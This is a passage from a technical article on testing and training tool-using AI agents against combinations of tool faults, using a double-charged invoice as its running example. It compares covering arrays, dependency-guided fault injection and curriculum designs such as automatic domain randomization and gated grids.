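The agent also responds to things that aren't on the list of faults, such as the wording of the task or an old error message in its context, and each of these can act as another condition. Programs have hidden conditions too, but a programmer can find them by reading the code.

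The software figures may be too low, because a database of reports contains only failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed. For *FATE and DESTINI*, Gunawi, Do and colleagues looked through more than 1,300 issue reports for the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), which stores copies of data on many machines. Apart from five they had submitted themselves, only three described problems caused by multiple failures, and most of those three came from live use rather than systematic tests.

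The services behind the agent are still ordinary software, and the duplicate charge needs only four conditions from them: the charge takes effect, the confirmation is lost, the list is out of date and the service doesn't honour idempotency keys. A pairwise array could easily miss that combination, but the developer can build some of the conditions into the task. If every test uses a charge that takes effect and a service that doesn't honour the keys, only the lost confirmation and the out-of-date list remain, and a pairwise array will include a test with both.

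### Testing different orders

A covering array doesn't specify the order in which faults occur. An out-of-date list of charges does no harm before the agent sends the charge, but the same fault after a timeout can lead to a duplicate charge. Yuan and colleagues found that the order of events mattered in 88% of the failures that needed more than one event, or about two thirds of all 198 failures.

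In one example, a user uploads a block of data to HDFS while only one storage machine is running. The system puts the block on a list of blocks that need another copy. The user then adds to the block, which changes its version number, but the list keeps the old number. When a second machine starts, the first doesn't send it the block because the two version numbers don't match. The block is left with a single copy, although uploading, adding data and starting a machine are all routine.

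Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, calculate how much order adds to the number of tests. Three changes to an image, each at six levels including zero, make 6³ = 216 combinations. One combination has no changes, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have three. Two changes can come in two orders and three changes in six, so the number of ordered tests is

1 + 15 + 2 × 75 + 6 × 125 = 916

By the same formula, the 1,024 combinations of five tool faults become 40,696 ordered tests, even if each fault occurs only once per episode.

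A sequence covering array reduces this number. It is a set of orderings in which any t events appear in every possible order, not necessarily one right after the other. For t = 2, two tests are always enough, one with the events in any order and one with that order reversed. For t = 3, the guide by Kuhn and colleagues gives six tests that replace the 24 possible orders of four events. Here are those tests with four tool faults as the events.

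| Test | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lost acknowledgement | Server error | Stale read | Rate limit |
| 2 | Stale read | Lost acknowledgement | Rate limit | Server error |
| 3 | Stale read | Server error | Rate limit | Lost acknowledgement |
| 4 | Rate limit | Lost acknowledgement | Stale read | Server error |
| 5 | Rate limit | Server error | Stale read | Lost acknowledgement |
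| 6 | Server error | Lost acknowledgement | Rate limit | Stale read |

The stale read follows the lost acknowledgement in tests 1, 4 and 6, so only these three could produce the duplicate charge. In test 6 a rate limit comes between the two, and the wait it imposes might give the list time to update. Covering more events doesn't take many more tests. Ten events have 3,628,800 possible orders, but 14 tests cover every order of any three of them.

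Some orders are impossible. For example, a late charge cannot take effect before the agent sends it. The tool that generates these arrays lets users exclude such orders by listing pairs of events that must not occur in a given order. The guide describes a test of a laptop with several devices attached. The test's eight steps had 40,320 possible orders, of which about 7,000 were valid and distinct, and the testers used 19.

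Those testers connected the devices themselves, so they controlled the order. But a tool-using agent chooses its own calls. The environment can hold back a stale read until an acknowledgement has been lost, but it can't make the agent read the list. A test therefore counts towards coverage only if the faults occurred in the planned order.

### Following the dependencies

Arrays give all faults equal priority. A developer who knows how a task reaches its result can start with the faults that would prevent that result.

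The fault-injection tool FATE, by Gunawi and colleagues, inserts failures wherever a distributed system reads or writes data on a disk or network. It identifies each possible failure by the place in the code, the machine involved, the type of message and the kind of failure, such as a crash or a lost connection. It runs the same workload repeatedly with different failures and records which ones it has tried. It tested more than 40,000 scenarios in several systems and found 16 new bugs.

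The paper describes an HDFS bug that takes two crashes to cause data loss. A client is writing a block to three machines when the third one crashes. The client should continue with the first two, but it wrongly drops the second and keeps the dead one. Its next attempt also fails, which leaves only the first machine. If that machine then crashes, no valid copy of the block remains. A test of either crash alone would leave the data stored somewhere, and might well pass.

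Even with an automatic tool, combinations of several failures took tens of hours to explore. Gunawi and colleagues therefore prioritised scenarios that differed from those already run, which let developers see distinct recovery behaviours about ten times faster than running every scenario. For tool faults, this would mean testing a timeout on a different kind of write before testing another timeout on the same charge.

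Lineage-driven fault injection is more selective, targeting the dependencies whose disruption is most likely to invalidate an outcome (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *When Messages Go Wrong*). For the invoice task, we could ask what the agent relies on to avoid charging twice. In an ordinary run, it relies on the confirmation. If the confirmation is lost, it can check the list of charges. If the list is also out of date, only an idempotency key or a person can help. We can therefore find the dangerous combination, a lost confirmation and an outdated list, in two steps instead of searching through 1,024 combinations.

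The same paper has evidence that such backups matter to language-model agents. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues disrupted messages between agents that worked together in a flat arrangement, a chain or a hierarchy. Despite the faults, agents in the flat arrangement completed 53% of tasks, compared with about 3% in the other two. Most of this advantage came from cases in which the agents could still get the evidence they needed by another path. A mechanism for recovering lost evidence also worked only when the fault had left at least one path unaffected. These faults affected messages between agents, not writes to a billing service, but the results support testing faults that remove a source of information together with its backup.

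The method can only find dependencies that the developer has recorded. It would miss an old error message that makes the agent careless later in the task, because nothing in the billing service depends on that message.

### Failures that remain after the corners pass

The best measurement of what a small set of tests misses comes from a study of models that answer questions about images. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) altered 1,500 questions, using five changes to the image, such as blur or compression, and five to the text, such as typing errors or random capital letters, each at four levels. Every question therefore had one clean version, 40 with a single alteration and 400 with both an altered image and an altered text. They ran all 441 versions on four models, collecting 2.6 million answers, so they could check any smaller set of tests against the complete results.

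The table covers only the questions that a model answered correctly in the clean version and in all 40 single tests. It shows how many of these the model got wrong in at least one of the 400 combinations. It also shows how many the model still got wrong in another combination after passing all 25 corners, where both alterations are at their maximum, or all 100 diagonal tests, where both are at the same level.

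| Model | Questions that passed all single tests | Failed some combination | Passed the corners but failed elsewhere | Passed the diagonals but failed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61.4% | 42.3% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 21.3% | 8.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 28.7% | 14.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 25.8% | 11.4% | 7.0% |

For the two Qwen models, more than a quarter of the questions that had passed every individual test failed at least one combined test. But only about 0.5% of all combined tests failed, so the results would have met almost any threshold based on an average.

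With 400 attempts per question, even rare random errors could affect a large share of questions. To check this, Wan and Wang reran every combination that the Qwen models had failed. About 90% failed again, compared with under 1% of matched tests that had passed before, so chance explains little of the result. The failures were also concentrated on certain questions. If every question had been equally vulnerable, about 4.6% of the Qwen2.5-VL questions would have failed two or more combinations, but 21.9% did. Grading errors explain some cases. The researchers reviewed 71 of the least certain failures, those on questions with only one failed combination, and confirmed 57.

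A question can pass at maximum severity and fail at a lower one, partly because each level was a separate alteration. A typing error at level 3 could fall on a different word from the ones at level 4, so the stronger version didn't contain the weaker one. Many of the failures that testing the corners missed were at adjacent combinations. For Qwen2.5-VL, tests with the image at level 4 and the text at level 3 revealed more than half of these missed failures.

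More severe tool faults aren't always more dangerous, so testing only combinations of extreme settings can miss a failure in the middle of the range. At the highest rate-limit frequency, for example, the service may refuse the agent's second charge and so prevent a duplicate that a milder setting would have allowed. Commit delays can have the opposite pattern. A two-minute delay may cause an agent that checks after one minute to fail, while a five-second delay won't.

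### Which tests find failures first

Wan and Wang also compared four ways to choose combined tests, with a limit of 25 per question. The first draws tests at random, the second uses a pairwise covering array, and the third starts with the most severe combinations. The fourth uses a learned order, which starts with the combinations on which the other three models failed most often, using a different set of images. The table shows the share of affected questions found with each method.

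| Order of tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL | LLaVA-1.5 | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% | 40% | 46% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% | 55% | 51% |
| Most severe first | 65% | 68% | 68% | 61% |
| Learned from other models | 80% | 80% | 79% | 66% |

For BLIP-2, the gain from the learned order over the most severe tests was too small to distinguish from chance. For the other models, it was between 11 and 15 percentage points. The advantage was larger with only ten tests. The learned order then found about 70% of the affected Qwen questions, compared with about 30% for the most severe tests. By 200 tests, the difference had almost disappeared.

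For every model, even the best of the 64 covering arrays did worse than the corners, which are the most severe tests. An array and the set of corners both test each of the 25 pairs of alterations once. But the corners always use the maximum level, while an array spreads its tests over all four levels, and the milder tests cause fewer failures.

The choice of factors also limited which combinations the arrays covered. Wan and Wang treated the type of image change, its level, the type of text change and its level as four factors. A pairwise array of these factors includes blur with typing errors, and blur at level 1, but not necessarily blur at level 1 with typing errors at level 2. If they had used only two factors, the altered image and the altered text, covering all pairs would have required all 400 tests. A developer who treats "fault type" and "severity" as separate factors could miss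 the same kind of combination. It's safer to make each fault a factor with its own levels, as in the 16-test array.

Learning the order in which to test combinations requires earlier test results. Screening 300 questions and running 25 combined tests on those that passed took between 10,000 and 13,000 model calls, while collecting results from three other models took more than 327,000. A learned order therefore makes sense only if those results already exist or will serve many later models. Training produces a series of similar agents, so a developer could reuse results from earlier checkpoints, but no one has yet shown that such an order works for tool faults.

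### Predicting larger combinations from smaller ones

Arif and colleagues try to predict the results of tests with three or four changes instead of selecting which ones to run. Their method, TestifAI, first runs every test with at most two changes. If the changes act independently, multiplying success rates predicts the remaining results. For example, if the success rates under three separate changes are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the predicted rate under all three together is 0.504. A statistical test checks whether independence is plausible by comparing the measured results for pairs of changes with the products predicted for them.

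Unlike the multiplicative prediction for two faults, this product isn't divided by the success rate without changes. That matters for one of the five models tested, which detects objects in street scenes and is right only 82% of the time on unaltered images. Even if two changes had no effect on its accuracy, the product would predict a drop to 67%.

When changes do interact, TestifAI uses a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest is trained on the results of the small combinations and predicts the results of the larger ones. With three changes at six levels each, it is trained on 91 tests and predicts the other 125. Arif and colleagues compared the predictions with actual results on four image tasks and one text task, and report an error of less than 7 percentage points for averages over groups of tests. For individual tests, more than 90% of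 the errors were within 10 points. Skipping the larger combinations cut the number of model runs by 58%. Also stopping each test once its average had settled cut the number by 62% to 83% in total on the four image tasks.

The largest errors matter more to an agent developer than the average ones. Where all three changes were at level 3 or higher, the error reached 10.9 points on one task. An error that large could make an agent that succeeds 80% of the time appear to meet a 90% threshold. The forest's training data also includes no tests with three changes, so it cannot learn about failures that occur only when all three are present. Arif and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running a modest number of three-way tests where such failures seem likely.

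For five tool faults at four levels, testing the small combinations would take 106 tests out of a possible 1,024. At 240 episodes each, that would be 25,440 episodes, almost seven times as many as the 16-test array. The developer would get an estimate for every combination and a separate result for each pair of faults. But because the estimates are averages, they could show a 99.5% success rate for some combination, roughly the rate for the Qwen models, without identifying which requests fail.

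Neither study involves tool use. TestifAI predicts the accuracy of classifiers and an object detector, and M3-Test covers question answering with models of up to 8 billion parameters. In both, the model gives one answer to one altered input. It doesn't write any data, it can't check and try again, and the alteration is always present. The results are a good reason to distrust a small set of passing tests, but the percentages don't predict how often an agent will fail on combined tool faults.

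### A rule for choosing

The table compares the five approaches for five faults, each at four levels. The counts for corners and diagonals include one set of tests for each of the ten pairs of faults.

| Approach | Number of tests | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency-guided search | A few per kind of task | Knowledge of what each outcome relies on |
| Corners | 10 | A scale on which higher severity is usually harder |
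| Equal-severity diagonals | 30 | The same kind of scale |
| Covering array | 16 for pairs, 64 for triples | A list of impossible combinations |
| Learned order | Any number | Full results from similar agents |

For a new environment, the developer should start by taking a successful run of each kind of task and removing each thing the agent relied on, first alone and then together with its backup. These tests are especially important where a mistake moves money or can't be undone.

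The ten corners come next, because they take few resources to test and exposed more failures per test than covering arrays in M3-Test. While a pair is at its maximum, the other faults should stay at normal levels unless the pair needs them. For instance, a test of commit delay and read lag also needs a timeout.

A covering array is the better choice when the developer doesn't know where failures are likely or wants to state exactly what the tests covered. The guide by Kuhn and colleagues suggests starting with pairs and increasing the strength until the tests find nothing new. With tool faults, it's better to start with triples if one fault has to occur before another can matter, as with timeouts and commit delays. If order matters too, the developer can apply a few orderings from a sequence covering array to the most dangerous combinations, since running all the array's orderings on all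 64 tests would take many more runs.

Diagonals are most useful for a pair that has already failed at its corner, because they show roughly where the failures start. The agent with the 300-second deadline fails when the commit delay and read lag add up to more than 300 seconds. Testing it with both delays at 100, 200 and 300 seconds would show that failures start when each delay is between 100 and 200 seconds. These tests wouldn't reveal a failure that occurs only when one delay is long and the other is short.

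Once several checkpoints have run the same full set of tests, most of the testing budget can follow a learned order. Some should still go to combinations that earlier agents passed, because a better model can fail tests that a weaker one passed. Qwen3-VL is more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL, but it got at least one version wrong on 78 of the 385 questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly in all 441 versions.

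## Widening joint ranges during training

An agent learns little from a combination of faults that it encounters too rarely, or so early in training that it always fails. A training programme therefore needs a schedule for when to introduce each combination and how often to repeat it. Published programmes for tool-using agents either schedule each kind of fault separately or have no such schedule.

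### Current practice

ToolRL-DR, the training method that Zhou and colleagues published with AgentRobustBench, randomizes tasks but has no curriculum. It applies one of 16 alterations to each of about 4,000 training tasks, such as a typo in the request or a second tool with the same name. None of the tasks contains a runtime error, yet a 3-billion-parameter model trained on them became better at handling such errors.

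The test for this covers 199 tasks with six kinds of error, including timeouts and rate limits. Software intercepts the model's first call and returns an error in place of the result. The model gets full credit if it then makes the correct call. Errors lowered the model's success rate by 31.5 percentage points after training on unaltered tasks and by 23.1 points, about 27% less, after training with ToolRL-DR.

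Zhou and colleagues attribute this to more persistent retrying. Out of 1,194 tests with errors, failures fell from 808 to 702, and cases where the model gave up without another call fell from 380 to about 240. Part of the gain, though, reverses the effect of earlier training on unaltered tasks, which had made the model worse at recovering. Before any reinforcement learning, its gap was only 23.7 points.

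Retrying a timed-out write could be harmful if the write has already taken effect. This is an inference from Zhou and colleagues' scoring, not something they tested. If all 1,194 tests had been charges that went through before the error arrived, every retry scored as correct would have been a double charge, and ToolRL-DR would have raised the number of double charges from 386 to 492. An agent could avoid this by checking before it retries, but the training doesn't give it a reason to check.

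Training with runtime errors doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen et al., 2026) trains agents with nine kinds of tool failure, but a timeout always prevents the call from executing, so retrying is never dangerous. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai et al., 2026) defines tool noise as a change to the tool's original response. Taken literally, this means that the call has already executed, so every failed write is a lost acknowledgement. An agent could learn to always retry in the first environment and never retry in the second.

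Both projects have a curriculum. *Bench2Robust* has five phases. Early tasks are mostly ones where retrying can work, and later phases add tasks where the agent must switch tools or give up. Measurements such as how often the agent escalates an impossible task determine when the next phase begins. On new retail tasks with failures, training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 20.1% to 26.4%, and it did not lower the rate on tasks without failures.

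NoisyAgent, the method of Chen, Cai and colleagues, is closer to ADR. It runs each task several times, some with noise and some without, and compares the success rates. When the gap for one type of noise falls below 5 points, the method makes that type more severe and more common, until half of all runs are noisy. On noisy tests, its agents scored 1 to 7 points higher than agents trained with the same algorithm but no noise. That comparison shows the benefit of training with noise, but not how much of the benefit comes from waiting for the gap to narrow before increasing the noise.

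NoisyAgent still expands each dimension separately, because each type of noise has its own gate. As of December 2026, no published study appears to train language-model agents with gates on combinations of faults. *GRADUS* (Ping, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a graded curriculum that exercises an environment's rules both singly and in combination, but it combines rules, such as an airline's refund policy, rather than faults. The curriculum raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, from 59% to 89%.

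A developer who wants to widen ranges jointly therefore has to adapt methods from robotics. Four designs are plausible: ADR with added pair tests, a grid of combinations, a single gate on overall success, and a sampler that searches for hard cases.

### Adding pair tests to ADR

The smallest change is to give ADR a boundary test for every pair of faults:

1. Keep ADR's separate ranges and its usual boundary tests.
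2. For each pair, fix both faults at their upper limits, draw the others from their ranges, and store the scores in a buffer for that pair.
3. Widen a fault's range only when its own average and the averages of all its pairs reach the threshold.
4. Train on the pair tests as well, as ADR does with its boundary tests.

Six faults have six single limits and 15 pairs of limits. Testing each for 240 episodes takes 5,040 episodes per round, compared with 1,440 for ADR alone. The agent also gets practice from the extra tests. If half of all episodes are tests, each pair of limits gets 2.4% of all episodes.

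Pair tests would detect an agent that always fails when two severities both exceed 0.9. Its average score on ADR's boundary tests is still 0.9 at full range, but its average score on the pair test is 0 once both limits exceed 0.9.

The programme can make little use of this information, because the permitted combinations still form a box. Keeping both limits at 0.9 excludes 19% of the combinations to avoid the 1% that fail. For the agent with a 300-second deadline, the pair test stops growth at 150 seconds for each delay, even earlier than ADR, which stops at 167. The box then covers only half of the combinations the agent can handle.

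Testing two faults at their limits can still miss failures that need three. If the agent fails only when three severities all exceed 0.9, its success rate still averages 0.9 in a test with two of them at their limits.

### Opening a grid one cell at a time

A grid replaces the ranges with a list of combinations, each with its own gate. Suppose the environment has six faults: a timeout, a stale read, a rate limit, a server error, a truncated response and a renamed argument. Each fault has a level from 0 (off) to 3. For a stale read, levels 1 to 3 might return data that is 30, 120 and 300 seconds old. Half of the timed-out charges take effect, so no fixed rule about retrying can pass.

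A cell is one combination of levels for the six faults. Each fault is either off or at one of three levels, so the grid has 4⁶ = 4,096 cells. Of these, 18 have a single fault (6 × 3) and 135 have two (15 pairs × 9 combinations of levels).

A cell opens only after the agent has passed all of its milder neighbours, which are the cells with one fault set one level lower. For example, a level 2 timeout with a level 1 stale read has two milder neighbours: a level 1 timeout with the same stale read, and a level 2 timeout alone. The procedure is:

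```
passed = {the clean cell, with all six faults off}

repeat until the episode budget runs out:

    open = all cells with one or two faults that
             - are not in passed,
             - have all their milder neighbours in passed, and
             - have had fewer than 5 tests
    if open is empty: stop

    train the agent on a mix of cells from passed and open

    for each cell in open:
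        run 240 test episodes on tasks kept out of training
        if 216 or more succeed: add the cell to passed

    choose 5 cells with faults at random from passed and retest them:
        if 168 or fewer of 240 episodes succeed,
        remove the cell from passed and reset its test count
```

If the agent passes every test at the first attempt, the grid opens in six rounds.

| Round | New cells with one fault | New cells with two faults | Levels of the new pairs |
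|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 30 | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 45 | 1 and 3, or 2 and 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 30 | 2 and 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 15 | 3 and 3 |

The grid can represent shapes that a box can't. For the agent with the 300-second deadline, suppose the commit delay and the read lag each have levels of 100, 200 and 300 seconds. The agent can pass each delay alone at every level, as well as the three pairs that add up to 300 seconds or less. Three more pairs open, each adding up to 400 seconds, but the agent fails them. The remaining three never open. The agent still practises with a delay of 300 seconds, but not with two such delays together.

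This procedure assumes that a milder combination is easier, which isn't always true. For example, a severe rate limit can block a duplicate charge. If the agent fails a pair with both faults at level 1, the other eight cells for that pair stay closed, even if it could handle some of them. Occasionally testing a few closed cells would reveal such cases.

The limit of five tests stops a cell that no policy can solve from using up the budget, but it's better to remove such cells before training starts. The grid leaves out combinations of three or more faults. Including all triples would add 540 cells and, at 240 episodes per cell, 129,600 test episodes.

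### What the grid takes to run

The budget below assumes that each cell needs two tests on average and that the programme takes 12 rounds. As in the original ADR work, half of all episodes are tests.

| Use | Episodes |
|---|---|
| First test of 153 cells | 36,720 |
| Second test of each cell | 36,720 |
| Retests, five cells in each of 12 rounds | 14,400 |
| Training | 87,840 |
| Total | 175,680 |

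In the travel-planning experiments from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, a model with 3 billion parameters made 40,000 training attempts in 176 GPU-hours. At that rate, the whole grid would take about 770 GPU-hours. A model with 7 billion parameters took about twice as long for the same number of attempts.

Smaller tests would shorten this but let more weak agents pass. The table shows the chance that an agent passes a 90% gate when its true success rate is lower. The values in the third column are for an agent that doesn't improve between tests.

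| True success rate | One test of 240 episodes | At least one pass in five tests of 240 | One test of 60 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 3% |
| 85% | 1.5% | 7% | 18% |
| 88% | 20% | 67% | 41% |

As the number of cells grows, more of them will pass by luck. If the agent's true success rate were 85% in all 135 pair cells, about two would pass in each full set of tests. For combinations that can cost customers money, the developer could require a second pass on new tasks, which lowers the chance of passing with an 85% success rate from 1.5% to about 0.02%.

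These figures assume independent episodes, so the tests should use 240 different tasks if possible.

A weak model might never reach 90%, even without faults. For such a model, the gate could compare performance in each cell with performance on clean tasks, as NoisyAgent does. Both measurements have sampling error, so estimating the gap between them as precisely as a single score takes more episodes.

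### How much easy work to keep

The grid determines which cells the agent may practise on, but the developer must still divide the training episodes between them. A reasonable starting point is 30% clean tasks, 20% single faults and 50% pairs. In the first two rounds no pairs are available for training, so their share goes to single faults. Clean and single-fault tasks therefore make up 58% of training over the 12 rounds.

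Nobody has tested these exact shares, but several experiments support keeping easy tasks. In the travel-planning study, a model trained only on hard tasks succeeded 25.9% of the time. Training on the same number of tasks, split 4:3:3 between easy, medium and hard, raised that to 49.9%. Training only on easy tasks gave 45.3%, so leaving out the easy tasks lowered the success rate far more than leaving out the harder ones.

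According to the study, frequent tool failures do harm because they leave the model fewer successful attempts to learn from. The grid limits this problem by starting with clean tasks and single mild faults.

*BuggyMLE* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to repair machine-learning code, starting with 1–5 injected bugs, then 10–12, then 30–34. After all three stages, the model also did better than the original on general software problems. Versions trained only on the easy or the hard stage did worse than the original.

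However, Zhou and colleagues found that including clean tasks in training made little difference to performance on clean tasks. Their model scored 64.3% on clean tasks when trained only on altered tasks, and 65.8% when trained on an equal mix of clean and altered tasks. But the alterations changed only what the model read, and a correct first call still succeeded. Faults during execution can leave the agent with few successes, so clean tasks are probably more important in a fault curriculum.

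### Why rare combinations teach so little

Suppose each of the six faults occurs independently in 5% of training episodes, with its three levels equally likely. Two particular faults are then both at level 3 in one episode in 3,600, or about 24 of 87,840 training episodes.

Even those 24 may teach the agent nothing. Many projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that runs a task several times and compares the attempts. Each attempt gets an advantage

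A = (r − μ)/σ

where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are the same and the group provides no gradient, as *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) explains. In *Bench2Robust*, 38% of training tasks had no variation in reward until the developers added partial credit.

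With groups of eight and a success rate of s, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − s⁸ − (1 − s)⁸

The 24 episodes make three groups. The grid gives each pair cell about 271 training episodes on average, or 34 groups. The table shows how many of these groups would provide a signal.

| Success rate in the cell | Groups with mixed results | Useful groups out of 3 | Useful groups out of 34 |
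|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 0.4 | 5 |
| 10% | 57% | 1.7 | 19 |
| 30% | 94% | 2.8 | 32 |

Oversampling therefore helps, but the success rate matters too. This is the main argument for opening cells in order, because an agent that has just learned to handle the milder neighbours is more likely to succeed sometimes in the new cell. If it still never succeeds, partial credit can restore a training signal, but the developer has to make sure that a duplicate charge earns no credit.

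All attempts in a group should have the same faults. Otherwise, training compares a careful attempt that had two faults with easy attempts that had none, and the careful attempt's low relative score may discourage correct behaviour. NoisyAgent avoids part of this problem by calculating advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts.

A developer should oversample chosen combinations rather than draw all 4,096 cells equally often. With equal draws, four or more faults would be active in 83% of episodes, and only one episode in 4,096 would be clean. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) takes a similar approach to oversampling for single faults. It sorts 24,510 error messages from agent benchmarks into eight families and balances the faults it injects, so that the agent sees enough of the rare ones to learn from them.

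Oversampling also changes what the agent learns to expect. If half of the timeouts in training come with a stale read, but only 5% do in the real service, the agent may learn to wait several minutes after every timeout. Waiting would prevent duplicate payments but delay many ordinary ones.

The developer can correct for this by multiplying each episode's contribution by its real frequency divided by its training frequency. The agent then optimizes for realistic conditions but still learns from more examples of the rare case. But rare failures again contribute little to the total, so the reward needs an explicit penalty for double charges. With or without this correction, completion times on ordinary tasks would show whether the agent has become too cautious.

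### A single gate on overall success

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, replace ADR's many gates with one. Their method, DORAEMON, looks for the most varied distribution of environments in which the agent still succeeds often enough:

maximize H(ν) subject to G ≥ α

H(ν) is the entropy of the distribution ν, G is the probability of success over the whole distribution, and α is the required success rate. Each round has four steps:

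1. Draw K environments from the current distribution and train the agent in them.
2. Use the results to estimate how often the agent would succeed under other, similar distributions.
3. Move to the distribution with the highest entropy that still meets α, within a limit on how far it can change at once.
4. If success has fallen below α, first look for a nearby distribution where the agent does better.

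The estimate in step 2 needs no new episodes. It gives each old result a weight based on how much more or less likely its environment would be under the new distribution:

G ≈ (1/K) Σₖ [ν_new(ξₖ)/ν_old(ξₖ)] · σₖ

Here ξₖ is the setting of environment k, and σₖ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The method needs step 4 because the estimate can be too high.

DORAEMON did better than ADR in all six simulated tasks. In a further task, pushing a box with an unknown centre of mass, DORAEMON succeeded in 60% of 30 trials on a real robot arm, compared with 27% for ADR. Tiboni and colleagues suspect that ADR uses its data poorly because each boundary test can update only one parameter.

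However, a single gate is worse than ADR at detecting failures on rare combinations. The agent that fails when both severities exceed 0.9 succeeds in 99% of the full square, so it would pass even a 95% gate. Its success rate in ADR's boundary tests averages 90%, which is at least a larger drop. Tiboni and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their experiments, so an agent could fail half of all episodes and still pass.

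DORAEMON also treats the parameters as independent, drawing each from its own Beta distribution, a flexible curve over a fixed range. Like ADR's, its distribution therefore can't leave out just one corner of the joint range. Tiboni and colleagues note that the method could use other distributions, but the Gaussians they tried were also independent.

Some related methods learn a joint distribution. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues, 2019) uses a multivariate Gaussian, which can represent correlations between parameters. For example, it could favour settings where one delay is long and the other short. But its region of high probability is a single ellipse, so it can't closely fit a square with one corner missing.

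A normalizing flow, a neural network that transforms simple random numbers into draws from a learned joint distribution, can fit more complicated shapes. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (Curtis, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents GoFlow, which rewards its flow for high agent performance, high entropy and gradual change. In simulated robot tasks, GoFlow's agents handled at least as much of the parameter space as agents trained with ADR or DORAEMON. Its advantage was largest when the solvable region was off-centre or irregular, but its results varied more because the flow was sometimes unstable. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a flow to randomize 25 parameters of simulated buildings.

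A more flexible distribution doesn't solve the problem of the average. On the grid, the distribution with the highest entropy for a required success rate has the form

p(c) ∝ exp(λ · s(c))

where s(c) is the success rate in cell c, and λ is zero or just large enough to reach α. If the agent already meets α when all cells are equally likely, λ is zero. A cell in which the agent always fails then gets the same share as every other cell. The distribution could reduce that cell's share or the programme could add practice there, but the gate gives neither any reason to.

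### A sampler that looks for hard cases

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, train a second model to choose the environments. (They also abbreviate the method to ADR, but it is different from automatic domain randomization.) It works as follows:

1. A group of 10 or 15 small policies each proposes a complete environment setting.
2. The agent runs once in each proposed environment and once in a standard one.
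3. A classifier learns to tell which kind of environment each run came from.
4. The small policies earn a reward when the classifier can recognize their environments, because this suggests that the agent behaves differently there.
5. The agent trains only on the runs from the proposed environments.

Each proposal sets all the parameters together, so the parameters aren't sampled independently. In one experiment, a robot arm had to push a puck to a target. Low friction and low damping together made the puck slide after contact, which made the task harder. This happened in only a quarter of the training environments. The sampler drew from the hardest region more often, and the resulting agent outperformed one trained on uniform samples in all but one of the test regions.

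Half of the episodes are runs in the standard environment, which the agent doesn't train on. The sampler can also keep choosing impossible tasks. When Mehta and colleagues let the engine strength of a simulated moon lander go as low as 6, the sampler concentrated on values below about 8, where landing was almost impossible, and the agent learned poorly. Raising the minimum solved the problem. Curtis and colleagues point out that methods of this type usually assume that every environment is solvable.

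The sampler's reward would probably need to change for tool faults. A timeout leaves an error message in the record, so the classifier could recognize it even when the agent recovers perfectly. The sampler would then be rewarded for producing visible faults, whether or not they harm the agent's performance. A better reward would favor combinations in which the agent succeeds about half the time. This would also steer the sampler away from impossible tasks, and the GRPO groups already provide the success rates.

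The sampler might draw a harmful combination of four faults that nobody would have thought to test. But it doesn't work through a list of pairs, so using it doesn't show that the agent has practised every pair.

### Choosing a design

| Design | Draws faults independently? | Extra work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR with pair tests | Yes | 5,040 tests per round for six faults | Must restrict whole ranges to avoid one corner |
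| Grid | No | At least 36,720 tests for six faults | Leaves out triples and assumes that milder is easier |
| Single gate, as in DORAEMON | Yes, in the published version | No extra episodes | A good average hides small corners |
| Sampler, as in *Active Domain Randomization* | No | One standard run for each training run | Can concentrate on impossible tasks |

For an agent that handles payments, the grid is the most suitable of the four because it produces a separate result for each dangerous pair of faults. The developer can limit the grid to those pairs. If five have been identified that could lead to a double charge, the grid needs 45 pair cells and 18 single cells, or 15,120 tests if every cell passes at the first attempt. ADR can still supply some of the training episodes, since its independent draws occasionally combine three or more faults.

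Pair tests are a good first step for a developer who already uses ADR. If they all pass, a grid may not be necessary.

### Comparing the grid with ADR

Whether a grid would produce a better agent than ADR is an open question. An experiment could answer it by training the same model in four ways, from the same starting checkpoint and on the same tasks:

- ADR with a separate range for each of the six faults.
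- The grid, with the training mix described above.
- The same mix of clean, single-fault and pair tasks, but with every pair cell available from the start and no gates.
- Clean tasks only.

With the grid, the agent sees more pairs and sees them in a particular order. Without an ungated version for comparison, any benefit of extra practice could look like a benefit of gating.

All four versions should get the same computing budget, with tests counted toward it. The budget should preferably be measured by the text the model generates and the number of training updates rather than by episodes, since episodes with several faults tend to be longer. The version without gates can use for training the computing that the grid uses for tests.

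After training, every agent should take the same tests on new tasks: the clean cell, all 153 cells with one or two faults, and a random selection of three-fault combinations. The main results would be exactly-once success and the rate of double charges, both on average and in the worst cells. ADR might do better on three-fault combinations because its ordinary episodes mix all six faults, while the grid never combines more than two.

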